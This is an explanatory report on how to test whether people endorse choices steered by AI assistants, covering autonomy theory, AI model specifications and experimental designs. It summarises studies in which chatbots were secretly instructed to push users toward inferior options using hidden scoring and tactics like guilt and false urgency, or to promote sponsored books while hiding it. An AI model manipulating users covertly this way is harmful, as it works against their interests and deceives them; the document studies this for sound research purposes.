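# Testing whether people endorse AI-influenced choices or only comply with them

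## What it means to endorse a choice rather than comply

AI assistants help people make choices, such as between insurance policies, medical treatments or job offers, and an assistant's behaviour affects what people pick. Counting how many people took the option the assistant favoured measures the size of that effect, but not whether they endorse the choice, meaning that they would stand by it after properly considering the alternatives and what influenced them. Economists, psychologists and doctors faced the same question long before chatbots, over default pension plans, cafeteria layouts and the way surgeons describe the odds, and they developed most of the methods for answering it.

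Suppose a workplace assistant helps employees choose between two pension plans. Plan A charges a joining fee and then a low annual fee. Plan B has no joining fee but a higher annual one, so A is cheaper for most employees, though not for those who will leave within a few years. B also lets members keep their savings out of industries they object to, and some people will pay extra for that. The assistant favours A by listing it first, describing it more warmly, recommending it to anyone who asks, and opening the enrolment form with A already ticked.

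Four employees choose between A and B using an assistant that favours A by design. Helen takes A, and when she later sees the fees side by side and learns about the assistant's design, she says she would take A again. Marcus also takes A, because the box was already ticked. After seeing the same material, he says he would rather have paid more and kept his money out of tobacco. Dana plans to leave in two years, so she ignores the recommendation and takes B, and nothing she learns afterwards changes her mind. Owen takes B because he dislikes software that pushes him. Three years later he is still at the firm, has paid more for a feature he never uses, and wishes he had followed the recommendation.

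| | Stands by the choice on reflection | Does not stand by it |
|---|---|---|
| Took A, as the assistant favoured | Complies and endorses (Helen) | Complies without endorsing (Marcus) |
| Took B | Refuses and endorses the refusal (Dana) | Refuses and later regrets it (Owen) |

The enrolment records show only which row of this table each person belongs in. Someone relying on them alone would conclude that the assistant succeeded with Marcus and failed with Dana, and would be wrong about both. Owen's case shows that people can go against an assistant without thinking the matter through.

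### Steers, nudges, compliance and endorsement

A *steer* is any feature of an assistant's behaviour that makes people more likely to choose one option, including advice, framing, ordering and defaults. A *nudge* is a steer that changes how the options are presented without removing any of them or changing their price much. The ticked box is a nudge. Leaving plan B off the list would be a steer but not a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Sunstein counts reminders, warnings and disclosure of information as nudges, along with default rules, so the line between nudging and advising is loose.

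*Compliance* means choosing the option the assistant favoured, whatever the person thinks of it and whether or not the assistant caused the choice. An employee who had chosen A before opening the chat complies just as Marcus does.

*Reflective endorsement* means still standing by a choice after learning about the alternatives, the reasons and the influence on it. Learning about any of the three can change a person's mind. Marcus stopped approving of his choice when he saw what plan B offered. Someone else might still approve after comparing the two plans, and change their mind only on hearing about the ticked box.

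It also helps to specify what a person is endorsing. Helen could stand by plan A and still object to how the assistant led her to it. She could also approve of workplace assistants favouring cheap pensions as a policy, but think A was wrong for her. Surveys of nudging mostly measure approval of the policy. Sunstein cites strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia in favour of nudges toward healthy lifestyles. He accepts that people may approve of nudges in general without wanting to be nudged themselves, though he thinks the evidence suggests they do both. Asking Marcus about either would not reveal that he regrets his pension.

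### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein consider a nudge good if it makes choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". The phrase is meant to stop designers from substituting their own idea of what is good for people. It does not specify when choosers should judge, and their answer can differ before the choice, just after it, and later with more information.

The advantage of using the judgement people held before the choice is that the steer cannot have influenced it. Sunstein gives the case of Edna, a professor who thinks her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to joining. When the university switches to automatic enrolment, she does not opt out, and she is glad. He compares nudges of this kind to a GPS device, which supplies only the route to a destination the driver has chosen. The device is paternalistic about means, since it is meant to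 find a better route than the driver would, but not about ends.

People who struggle with self-control fit the same pattern. A smoker who wants to quit, and does so after seeing graphic warnings on the packet, welcomes the warnings both beforehand and afterwards. The economist Robert Sugden agreed that such cases meet the standard but doubted that many people would admit to having the problem. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue, while 22% disagreed. He calls this test preliminary, and the question was also very general. A person can admit to saving too little without agreeing that plan A is the solution.

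Often there is no earlier judgement to rely on. Few employees, for example, arrive with a view on joining fees. Asking them just after the choice solves that problem but creates a worse one, which Sunstein illustrates with a patient who cannot decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he stands to lose without it, he agrees. If the doctor instead advises against it, stressing what he stands to lose by having it, he also agrees. Either way he will think himself better off, so the doctor cannot use his approval to decide which advice to give. But if he were unhappy with the result, that would show the nudge had failed.

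The remaining option is the later, informed judgement, which is what people would think if they had the relevant information and were free of the relevant biases. For the hard cases, Sunstein suggests either studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people select when they have to choose actively. Sugden objects that the informed-judgement standard rests on "latent preferences" that the designer attributes to people, which makes it straightforwardly paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never meant to escape the charge of paternalism, only to limit what paternalists may do.

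The reply is fair, but anyone running a test still has to decide which information is relevant. More people will endorse A after reading a fact sheet on fees alone than after reading one that also covers tobacco. Reflective endorsement, as defined above, is a version of the informed judgement with two safeguards. The verdict comes from a real person rather than an economist's model of a person, and the information includes the steer itself.

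### What the philosophical accounts ask of a test

Philosophers of autonomy have spent decades on what makes a judgement a person's own, and their answers lead to different questionnaires.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt separated ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from desires about one's own desires. He gave most weight to whether a person wants a given desire to be the one that moves them to act. He compared an addict who hates the craving that drives him with an addict who is content to be driven by it. Both take the drug, much as Helen and Marcus both take plan A. A test based on this distinction has to ask about the motive as well as the plan. "You took A because it was already ticked. Is that how you want to choose a pension?" comes closer to this than "Are you satisfied with A?" In later work Frankfurt held that it makes no difference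 how someone came to identify with a motive, so a researcher who follows his account has no reason to reveal what the assistant did.

In papers from the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin argued that autonomy requires people to identify with their motives and to have what he called procedural independence, meaning that manipulation, deception and the like have not shaped their reflection. *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) shifted the emphasis from identifying with a particular desire to being able to reflect on one's desires and change them, but it kept the requirement of independence. This requirement affects where and how a test should ask about endorsement. Suppose an assistant recommends option A to Marcus, then asks him in the same chat whether he is happy with it, while its warm description of A is still on the screen. His yes may be another result of the assistant's influence. Somebody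 else should ask him, using neutral material, and he should have a real chance to switch.

John Christman's condition in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) is that a person would not have resisted the development of a desire had they attended to how it developed. Their reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of anything that inhibits self-reflection. *The Politics of Persons* (2009) revised the condition to require that the person would not feel alienated from the attitude after reflecting on its history. To test this, researchers would have to tell people how the assistant influenced them, give them time to think, and count how many disown the choice.

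Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts lead to different conclusions even in ordinary cases. Suppose an employee chose A for its low fees and is pleased to be someone who watches fees. She then learns that the assistant set out A's fees in full but hardly mentioned what B offers, and she feels used. She passed Frankfurt's test before learning this, but now fails Christman's. Another employee might learn the same thing and be indifferent. She passes Christman's test, which requires only that people not reject the attitude, but it is hard to call her indifference endorsement on Frankfurt's account. Two researchers with identical answers could therefore report quite different rates of endorsement, so they should say which standard they used.

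Many people will be indifferent about the choice they made. Sunstein mentions the busy cafeteria visitor who grabs the first item because deciding isn't worth the effort, and plenty of people treat pensions the same way. They may have no higher-order view of their choice until a researcher asks for one, which is a good argument for including "I don't mind either way" among the answers. Gary Watson raised a deeper objection in *Free Agency* (1975): a desire about a desire is only another desire, and it is unclear why it should have any special authority as the person's own view. A questionnaire can't resolve this, but researchers can state exactly what people knew when they gave their verdict and claim no more authority for it than that knowledge supports.

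### What AI developers have committed to

Reflective endorsement, an idea from philosophy, now appears in documents that AI companies write to shape their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, warns against flattering users or fostering excessive reliance on the model. It says, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if the model can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

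OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes the new version as reorganised around five values. One is human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

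The passage closest to reflective endorsement appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The passage directs the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can point out that the user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

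OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these red-line principles unchanged. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a rule added in the revision that is closer to the pension case: the model should not slant its answers, without the user's knowledge, based on what it knows about them. An assistant that remembered Marcus's money worries and tailored its pitch for A to them without telling him would break that rule.

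Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as described, so these texts are evidence only of what the companies intend. The texts are also written for a model in the middle of a conversation, which has to guess what the user would endorse. OpenAI's caution about predictions is sound, and it applies to researchers too. To find out whether employees endorse plan A, researchers need to show them the alternatives and how the AI influenced their choice, then ask whether they endorse it.

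### Why deferring to an adviser can be endorsed

In Anthropic's coding example, people can be right to rely on an assistant even if they learn nothing from it. Dworkin similarly held that wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make someone less autonomous, because a person can knowingly choose to let others decide.

Helen may be in this position. Suppose she knows little about pension charges and doesn't want to learn, but she knows that the assistant compares fees accurately, that her employer gains nothing when staff pick A, and that she can switch later. So she follows the assistant's advice on fees, and on reflection she stands by that policy as much as the plan. She could explain well why she trusted the assistant, but she would struggle to defend A on its merits. Researchers who asked her only about A's merits would wrongly record her as complying without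 thinking.

Her endorsement depends on those facts about the adviser. If the employer actually contributed less for members of plan A, she might well withdraw her endorsement, even if A were still the cheaper plan for her. But as long as the facts hold, her compliance is no sign of a fault in her or the assistant. When most people have the same interest, many of them should comply with good advice, though many will also comply with a pre-ticked box they never read.

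## What to compare a steered choice with

Suppose 70% of employees take plan A when the workplace assistant favours it. Some of them would have taken A anyway, so researchers can't tell from this figure how many people the assistant influenced. They need a second group that chose without being steered towards A. That group could have no assistant, an assistant that sticks to facts, a form with no box ticked, or an assistant that favours plan B, and each of these can give a different estimate of the steer's effect.

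### Why no choice is completely unsteered

A form listing two plans has to put one first. Researchers can randomise the order so that it favours neither plan on average, but each employee still sees one plan at the top, and some will pick it for that reason.

Neutral answers have a similar problem, because every answer leaves something out. An assistant can describe both plans accurately and still spend three sentences on fees and half a sentence on tobacco. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed chatbots to promote certain books and analysed how they did it. The chatbots wrote about 67 more words on each promoted book than on the others. Attaching caveats to competing books and describing them flatly were the tactics most strongly linked with shoppers picking a promoted book. Neither tactic requires a false statement. The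 evidence is only correlational, since the chatbots varied their tactics from one conversation to the next, but it suggests that an assistant can steer people substantially by what it plays down.

"Unnudged" therefore has no single meaning. Researchers have to decide which feature of the assistant they are testing and keep everything else as similar as possible in both groups.

### No assistant, or only the facts

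Comparing the steered group with people who had no assistant shows what would happen if the employer introduced this assistant. But the difference between the groups combines the effect of steering with the effect of help, because the assistant pushes plan A and also explains what an annual fee is and saves people from reading two brochures.

Suppose 45% of employees choose A without an assistant, 60% with an assistant that only explains the facts, and 70% with the steered one. Explaining the facts then accounts for 15 points of the 25-point increase, and steering accounts for the other 10. Without the facts-only group, a critic could attribute all 25 points to manipulation, and the employer could attribute them all to education. Help and steering can also cancel out. If clear explanations lead some people to realise that B suits them, while the warm description of A draws others to A, the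 totals may barely change even though the assistant altered many choices.

A facts-only assistant is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the push, provided that its facts are even-handed. Google DeepMind used a different control when it tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Some participants discussed a topic in policy, finance or health with a model that argued for one side. The control group read static information cards, which the researchers had also selected to favour one outcome. This comparison measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, but it can't measure the effect of one-sidedness because both groups were exposed to it. A difference of zero could mean that the chat and the cards pushed people equally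 hard.

### Active choice and assistants that ask questions

In an *active choice* condition there is no default, and the person must pick an option. If the assistant behaves identically in both groups and only the ticked box is removed, the difference in plan A's share is the effect of the box. Sunstein suggested using informed people's active choices as a guide to what they really want, but requiring people to choose doesn't inform them. Someone with no view on pensions still has to pick a plan, and may click the one at the top. Employees may also take the ticked box as a sign that the employer has checked the plans, so removing it removes some advice as well.

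Another option is an assistant that asks questions instead of recommending anything. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* proposes a Socratic recommender that helps users work out "what the user wants to want", which is close to Frankfurt's idea of desires about one's own desires. The paper argues that this isn't paternalistic because the system directs people only toward preferences that are their own. But the choice of questions can still steer people by drawing their attention to some considerations over others. An assistant that asks "How much do low fees matter to you?" will send more people to plan A than one that asks "Do you mind what your savings pay for?"

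Replacing an assistant that recommends an option with one that asks questions removes the recommendation and makes people think harder. If more people in the questioning group stand by their choices, either change could be the reason. Adding a group whose assistant gives only facts would help separate the two effects.

### Steering people in opposite directions

In an *opposite-steer design*, researchers randomly give half the employees an assistant that favours A and the other half one that favours B. Both groups spend time with an assistant and get a recommendation, so if the two assistants are otherwise well matched, any difference in the share who choose A comes from the direction of the steer. The design doesn't need a neutral assistant. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used it with data analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, flipping a coin to set which of two defensible options each analyst's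 AI agent favoured.

The drawback of this design is that it has no unsteered group. Suppose 70% of people take A when the assistant favours A, and 30% when it favours B. The direction of the steer changes the share by 40 points, but the unsteered share is unknown. It could be 50%, or it could be 68%, in which case steering toward A added only 2 points and steering toward B removed 38. An employer who plans to steer people only toward A would want to know the size of that effect alone. The design also can't show whether having an assistant helps people, because everyone has one. And it is hard to justify when one option is clearly worse. Steering half a company's employees toward higher pension fees might be acceptable if they can switch back free of charge, but steering half of a group of patients toward an inferior drug would not be.

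### A neutral agent and two manipulative ones

One way around the ethical problem is to make the choices hypothetical. Sabour, Liu and colleagues did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), with 233 people recruited through the Chinese app WeChat and the research platform Prolific. Each person worked through three financial scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker, or three emotional ones, such as a fight with a close friend. Every scenario had four options. For the tracker, one met the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product available only for pre-order, an expensive one with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price and a subscription.

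Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers built three agents from the model GPT-4o and assigned each person to one of them. They instructed the neutral agent to give unbiased help and act for the user's benefit. The manipulative agent had a secret scoring system that awarded 100 points for moving the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and nothing for the best one. The third agent had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. All three received the user's scores on a short personality test.

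Sabour and colleagues treated a participant's highest-rated option as their choice. They counted a shift as harmful when the participant moved from the best option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another.

| Agent | Harmful shifts, financial | Harmful shifts, emotional | Shifts toward the best option, financial | Shifts toward the best option, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
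| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shifts, so a hidden goal was enough. (The preprint's abstract gives different financial rates, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27.)

The neutral agent's job was to serve the user, so it favored the option that served the user best. Nearly a third of the financial choices moved toward that option after a conversation with the neutral agent. The gap between the agents therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. But more than a quarter of financial choices got worse with the neutral agent, which the researchers attributed partly to biases in the underlying model. A group who rated the options twice without talking to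 any agent would have shown how much ratings change without a conversation.

Most participants called their agent helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% said this of the neutral agent, 86.8% of the manipulative one and 78.9% of the one with tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 87.1%, 86.4% and 75.6%. Each group had about 40 people, so the difference between 97.5% and 86.8% is about four people. Participants were rating the agent, not the option they had picked, and they answered before the researchers told them what the agents had been doing. The ratings show that people can be content with an adviser that works against them, but not whether they would endorse their choices.

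The study appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026 with a new title and a new headline figure. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the manipulative agents made people up to 38 percentage points more likely to prefer an inferior option in financial decisions and up to 20 points more likely in emotional decisions, which multiplied the odds by about five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* mistakenly reported this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often". A rise from 30% to 68%, for example, multiplies the odds by about five, but people choose the option only a little over twice as often.

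### Secretly sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested how well chatbots can sell things. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose, but the researchers later found that they couldn't send the books and paid people the price instead. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others one of five leading chatbots. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and secretly marked them as sponsored.

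Because sponsorship was random, it was unrelated to a book's quality or a reader's taste. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, however carefully they chose. This rate gives the experiment an unsteered baseline without an unsteered group. The principle is the same as in the opposite-steer design, since the chatbot promotes a given book to some readers and neglects it with others.

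| Condition | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
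| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Detection accuracy is the proportion of the books a person named as promoted that really were, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

The paper's headline comparison is between the search page and the persuading chatbot, with which sponsored picks nearly tripled. That comparison changes both the interface and the sales pitch. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first lets us separate the two effects. Moving from search to that chatbot added 4.4 points, which could easily be chance, while telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4, so persuasion accounts for most of the increase. Without the list-only chatbot, an advertiser could have argued that sponsored picks rose because people pay more attention to a conversation.

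The warning and labels reduced sponsored picks by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent reduced them by 20.5 points but made the steering much harder to spot. These two groups took part in February 2026, a few weeks after the other three, so comparing them with the earlier groups also assumes that similar people signed up both times.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, since people who had merely gone along would have readily taken the dollar. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The researchers chose the group sizes to detect differences of about 10 points in sponsored picks, so they could have missed a smaller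 drop in the share of people who kept the book. Each group's figure also includes people who would have picked the same book without any persuasion, and their contentment can mask second thoughts among those the chatbot persuaded.

Shoppers who used a chatbot reported more satisfaction than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book in the persuasion groups fell by about 5 percentage points from around a third, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall in the search group was too small to distinguish from chance.

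### How the groups stop being comparable

Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start of a study, but they can become different afterwards. In one large experiment, they became substantially different. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as the British government's "nudge unit", tested whether a chatbot called Pip reduced well-known biases (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). The final sample was 3,793 British and American adults. One group had no chatbot, one could click to use it, one had to send it at least one message before answering each question, and one had to use a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

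Required use of the ordinary chatbot had large effects:

- **Sunk costs.** Participants had booked a hotel meeting room when a better one became free. Having already paid in full, rather than just a deposit, made people without the chatbot 29 points more likely to stick with the hotel. With it, the difference was 16 points.
- **Outcome bias.** Taxi drivers had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Hearing that the trip had gone badly made people 32 points more likely to switch to the less reliable route without the chatbot, and 10 points with it.
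- **Anchoring.** Seeing a random high number instead of a low one raised the median guess at daily American births by about 24,000 without the chatbot and about 2,000 with it.
- **Decoys.** Adding an obviously poor magazine subscription to the menu, at the same price as an expensive bundle, cut the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 points without the chatbot and 30 with it. Pip could warn that the decoy pushes people toward the bundle, and then recommend the bundle.

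The question-asking version did not significantly reduce any of these four biases, though it made people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent.

But far fewer people finished when they had to use a chatbot. The share who finished and passed the attention checks was 94% with no chatbot, 83% with the optional one, 70% with the required one and 65% with the one that asked questions. The chatbot, Pip, took up to ten seconds to reply, and both required versions lengthened the median session from six minutes to nearly ten. Most of the drop therefore came from having to use a chatbot at all, and the questions lowered the share by perhaps another five points. This lends some support to a worry raised in the Socratic proposal, that people won't put up with being questioned.

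The people who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have above-median incomes than those who left. Among finishers, 42% of the group without a chatbot had used one before, compared with 50% of the group that faced questions. Some of the chatbot's apparent effect may come from people who dislike chatbots dropping out.

BIT used *Lee bounds* to estimate how much uneven dropout could have distorted its results. Suppose 100 employees in each group start choosing a pension plan. Without an assistant, 94 finish and 38 of them (40%) take plan A. With the steered assistant, 70 finish and 60% take A, so the apparent effect is 20 points. The group without an assistant has 24 extra finishers who would have quit if they had to use it. Nobody knows which 24 they are, so the method covers both extremes. If all 24 took B, removing them leaves 38 of 70 taking A, or 54%, and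 the effect shrinks to 6 points. If all 24 took A, removing them leaves 14 of 70, or 20%, and the effect grows to 40 points. The calculation assumes that the assistant never keeps anyone in the study who would otherwise have left. In the worst case, some of BIT's results could shrink substantially or even reverse. However, its estimates hardly changed when it included everyone who had answered a given question, whether or not they finished the study.

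Dropout is an even bigger problem when researchers measure endorsement. People who dislike being pushed by software tend to close the chat window. If they leave only the steered group, those who remain will look more content than the full group would have.

Researchers can cause the same damage by excluding people. BIT removed the fastest 5% of finishers from each group, so the cut-off depended on how long each version took. Salvi and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks and recruited replacements, which keeps the groups the same size even if many more people failed in one condition. Sabour and colleagues disqualified 19 people for not following the guidelines, and the effect of this depends on which agents those people had been using. It is safest to apply exclusion rules before assigning anyone to a condition. If that isn't possible, researchers should report the number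 removed from each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

It is better to keep participants who guess what the study is about in the main analysis, even though they may resist the steer to look independent or follow it to be obliging. Steering gives people something to notice, so excluding those who guess would remove more people from the steered group than from the neutral one. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 13.2% of people with the manipulative agent and 28.9% of those whose agent used tactics mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, while nobody with the neutral agent did. Without these people, the steered group would be more gullible than the neutral group. It is also better to give both groups the same cover story and ask about suspicions at the very end.

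There is a different selection problem when people choose whether to use the assistant, as they usually do outside experiments. Employees who open the chat are probably less sure about pensions than those who don't, so comparing users with non-users is a poor measure of the assistant's effect. Researchers can randomise who is offered the assistant and compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't. If the offer raises plan A's share from 45% to 51% and 30% of employees take it up, the effect among users is 6 divided by 0.3, or 20 percentage points, as long as the offer has no effect on people who ignore it.

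### Comparing people with themselves

In a between-person design, each participant experiences one condition. The groups have to be large because people's tastes vary, and the researcher never learns what any individual would have done in the other condition. In a within-person design, the same people go through several conditions or give the same rating more than once. This removes stable differences in taste from the comparison, so a smaller sample is enough, but each measurement can affect the next.

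Sabour and colleagues combined the two approaches. Each person had only one agent, but rated the options before and after the conversation, which showed who had changed their mind. Rating the options first may have weakened the steer. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, those who judged a case before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow bad advice. People who have no opinion before they consult an assistant could be easier to influence than Sabour and colleagues' participants. One compromise is to ask only a random half of each group for an initial rating and check whether it changes the result.

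The 233 participants each completed three scenarios, producing 699 sets of ratings, and one person's three sets are likely to resemble each other. The preprint compares shifts using chi-squared tests, which assume that every observation is independent, so its results look more certain than they are. The order of the scenarios may also have mattered. In the emotional scenarios, harmful shifts became somewhat more common as people went on, perhaps because they grew less wary of the agent, though the evidence for this trend was weak (p = 0.06).

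If the same people had switched between agents, *carry-over* could have been much worse. Someone who catches a manipulative agent recommending a dubious fitness tracker will probably distrust the next agent, even if it is honest. Randomising the order spreads this distrust evenly across the conditions but doesn't remove it. Comparing only each person's first condition removes it, but loses the advantage of needing a smaller sample.

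BIT tested for carry-over by removing the chatbot and giving everyone new decoy and sunk-cost questions, about gym classes and a cinema ticket. It found no significant differences between the groups, so Pip's advice apparently did not change how people handled similar problems a few minutes later. This is somewhat reassuring for studies in which each decision is about something new, but not for studies that repeat the same decision, because an employee who has learned plan A's fees from one assistant still knows them when talking to another. For a single choice like a pension, each employee should use only one version of the assistant before choosing, and researchers should save repeated questions for afterwards, to find out whether the choice lasts.

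## Estimating endorsement among the people the steer moved

Helen took plan A when the assistant favoured it, but we can't observe what she would have done if it had favoured plan B. She might have taken A anyway, or she might have followed the assistant to B. The steer affected her choice only in the second case, and a test of endorsement is mainly about people whose choices the steer affected.

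Suppose the employer runs an opposite-steer experiment, tossing a coin to decide whether each employee's assistant favours A or B. Afterwards a researcher shows everyone both plans, explains what the assistant was doing, and asks whether they stand by their choice.

| Share of each group | Assistant favours A | Assistant favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 65% | 40% |
| Choose A and endorse it | 50% | 36% |
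| Choose B | 35% | 60% |
| Choose B and endorse it | 33% | 53% |

When the assistant steers employees to plan A, 65% take it, and 50 of every 65 who take it (77%) endorse it. But 40% of employees take A even when the assistant pushes B, so about 40 of those 65 would have chosen A anyway. Of those 40, 36 endorse A, so the employer could still report 55% approval (36 of 65) even if every person the steer moved to A regretted it.

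### Consistent and moved choosers

A *consistent chooser* would pick the same plan whichever way the assistant steered. A *moved chooser* would pick whichever plan the assistant favoured. The method for telling how many there are of each comes from Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, who asked what economists can learn about people's preferences when choices shift with something that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. They call that feature the frame. Here the frame is the direction of the steer, and their four assumptions become:

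- *Frame separability.* The plan a person really prefers does not depend on which way the assistant steers. Goldin and Reck define the preferred option as the one that better serves the person's own aims, whatever those are.
- *Frame exogeneity.* The steer a person gets is unrelated to what they would choose under either steer. A coin toss guarantees this.
- *The consistency principle.* Anyone who would choose the same plan under both steers prefers that plan.
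- *Frame monotonicity.* The steer never pushes anyone the wrong way, so nobody takes A only when the assistant favours B.

Under monotonicity, only consistent choosers go against the assistant. The 40% who take A when steered to B would therefore take A under either steer, and the 35% who take B when steered to A would take B under either steer. Because the steer is randomly assigned, both percentages apply to the whole staff, so 75% are consistent choosers and 25% are moved choosers. By the consistency principle, the share of consistent choosers who prefer A is 0.40/0.75, or 53%. In general, if a share *p* choose A when steered to it and a share *q* choose A when steered to B, this share is *q*/(*q* + 1 − *p*). Goldin and Reck get the same 53% from the same percentages in an example about customers letting a company use their data.

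The workplace assistant steers in several ways at once, by listing an option first, describing it warmly, recommending it and ticking its box in advance. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) shows that the method still works if researchers compare a version in which every feature favours A with one in which every feature favours B. Each feature must also push everyone in the same direction, however the other features are set.

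Two of the assumptions are questionable when the steer comes from an AI assistant. One is separability, which is plausible for a pre-ticked box. But a recommendation can carry information, and people who are unsure what they want may reasonably treat it as a reason. Goldin and Reck consider whether employees might similarly read a pension default as advice from their employer. They point out that if employees had done so, those the firm had not enrolled automatically would have moved their contributions to the new default rate, and they did not. That evidence doesn't settle the worry for an assistant that openly gives advice.

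The consistency principle fails when people make the same mistake under both steers. An employee who never reads past the joining fee will turn down A whatever the assistant recommends, so the method will record him as preferring B. Goldin and Reck accept that their approach removes only the mistakes that the observed frame causes.

The 53% also doesn't measure what the moved choosers prefer. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks such people have no preference worth respecting needs no further estimate. But a test of endorsement has to cover the moved choosers, because the steer changed only their choices.

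### How to measure people nobody can identify

Although no researcher can point to a particular moved chooser, a subtraction gives the share of them who endorse A. In the group steered to A, the people who choose and endorse it are a mixture of consistent choosers and moved choosers. In the group steered to B, the moved choosers have all gone to B, so everyone who chooses and endorses A is a consistent chooser. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves the moved choosers who endorse A. Dividing by the size of the moved group turns this into a rate:

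(50% − 36%) / (65% − 40%) = 14/25 = 56%

So 56% of the people the steer moved to A endorse it, compared with 90% (36 of 40) of those who would choose A either way. The employer's 77% averages the two groups.

Researchers use the same subtraction when they offer people a treatment, such as a training course, and not everyone does as the offer suggests. They call the people who take the treatment only if offered it "compliers". This is narrower than compliance in this report, where Helen complies by taking A even if she would have taken it anyway. In *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variables Models*, Imbens and Rubin (1997) proved that researchers can recover the full distribution of compliers' outcomes with and without the treatment, as well as the average difference. The endorsement question in the pension test can therefore have seven possible answers instead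 of two, and researchers can still estimate how many of the choosers the steer moved are enthusiastic and how many are lukewarm.

In *Bootstrap Tests for the Effect of a Treatment on the Distribution*, Abadie (2000) developed tests of whether two such distributions differ and applied them to the earnings of Vietnam veterans. Military service reduced civilian earnings, and the loss appeared to be concentrated among low earners. An average would have hidden this, just as average endorsement could hide a small group who bitterly regret their pension choice.

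Alberto Abadie later published a weighting method that can also describe the compliers. If the coin toss puts half the staff in each group, the researcher gives a weight of plus one to everyone who chose with the steer and minus one to everyone who chose against it. Consistent choosers cancel out because half of them land in each group, leaving the moved choosers' average age, salary or length of service. These averages are useful before an employer introduces the assistant, since a steer that mostly moves new graduates raises different concerns from one that moves people close to retirement. The method is still central to the field. *Identification in Instrumental Variables Models* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of models, researchers can recover certain causal quantities if and only if a version of Abadie's weights exists.

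Dividing by 0.25 multiplies any sampling error in the 14-point difference by about four, so a study needs far more people to make this estimate than just to count choices.

### If the steer changes how unmoved people feel

The researcher asks people whether they stand by their choice instead of assuming it, so the endorsement formula doesn't need the consistency principle. It still needs random assignment and monotonicity, and it adds the assumption that the steer doesn't change endorsement among people whose choice it doesn't change. Imbens and Rubin call the equivalent condition the exclusion restriction. Without this assumption, the 36% measured in the group steered to B is the wrong number to subtract.

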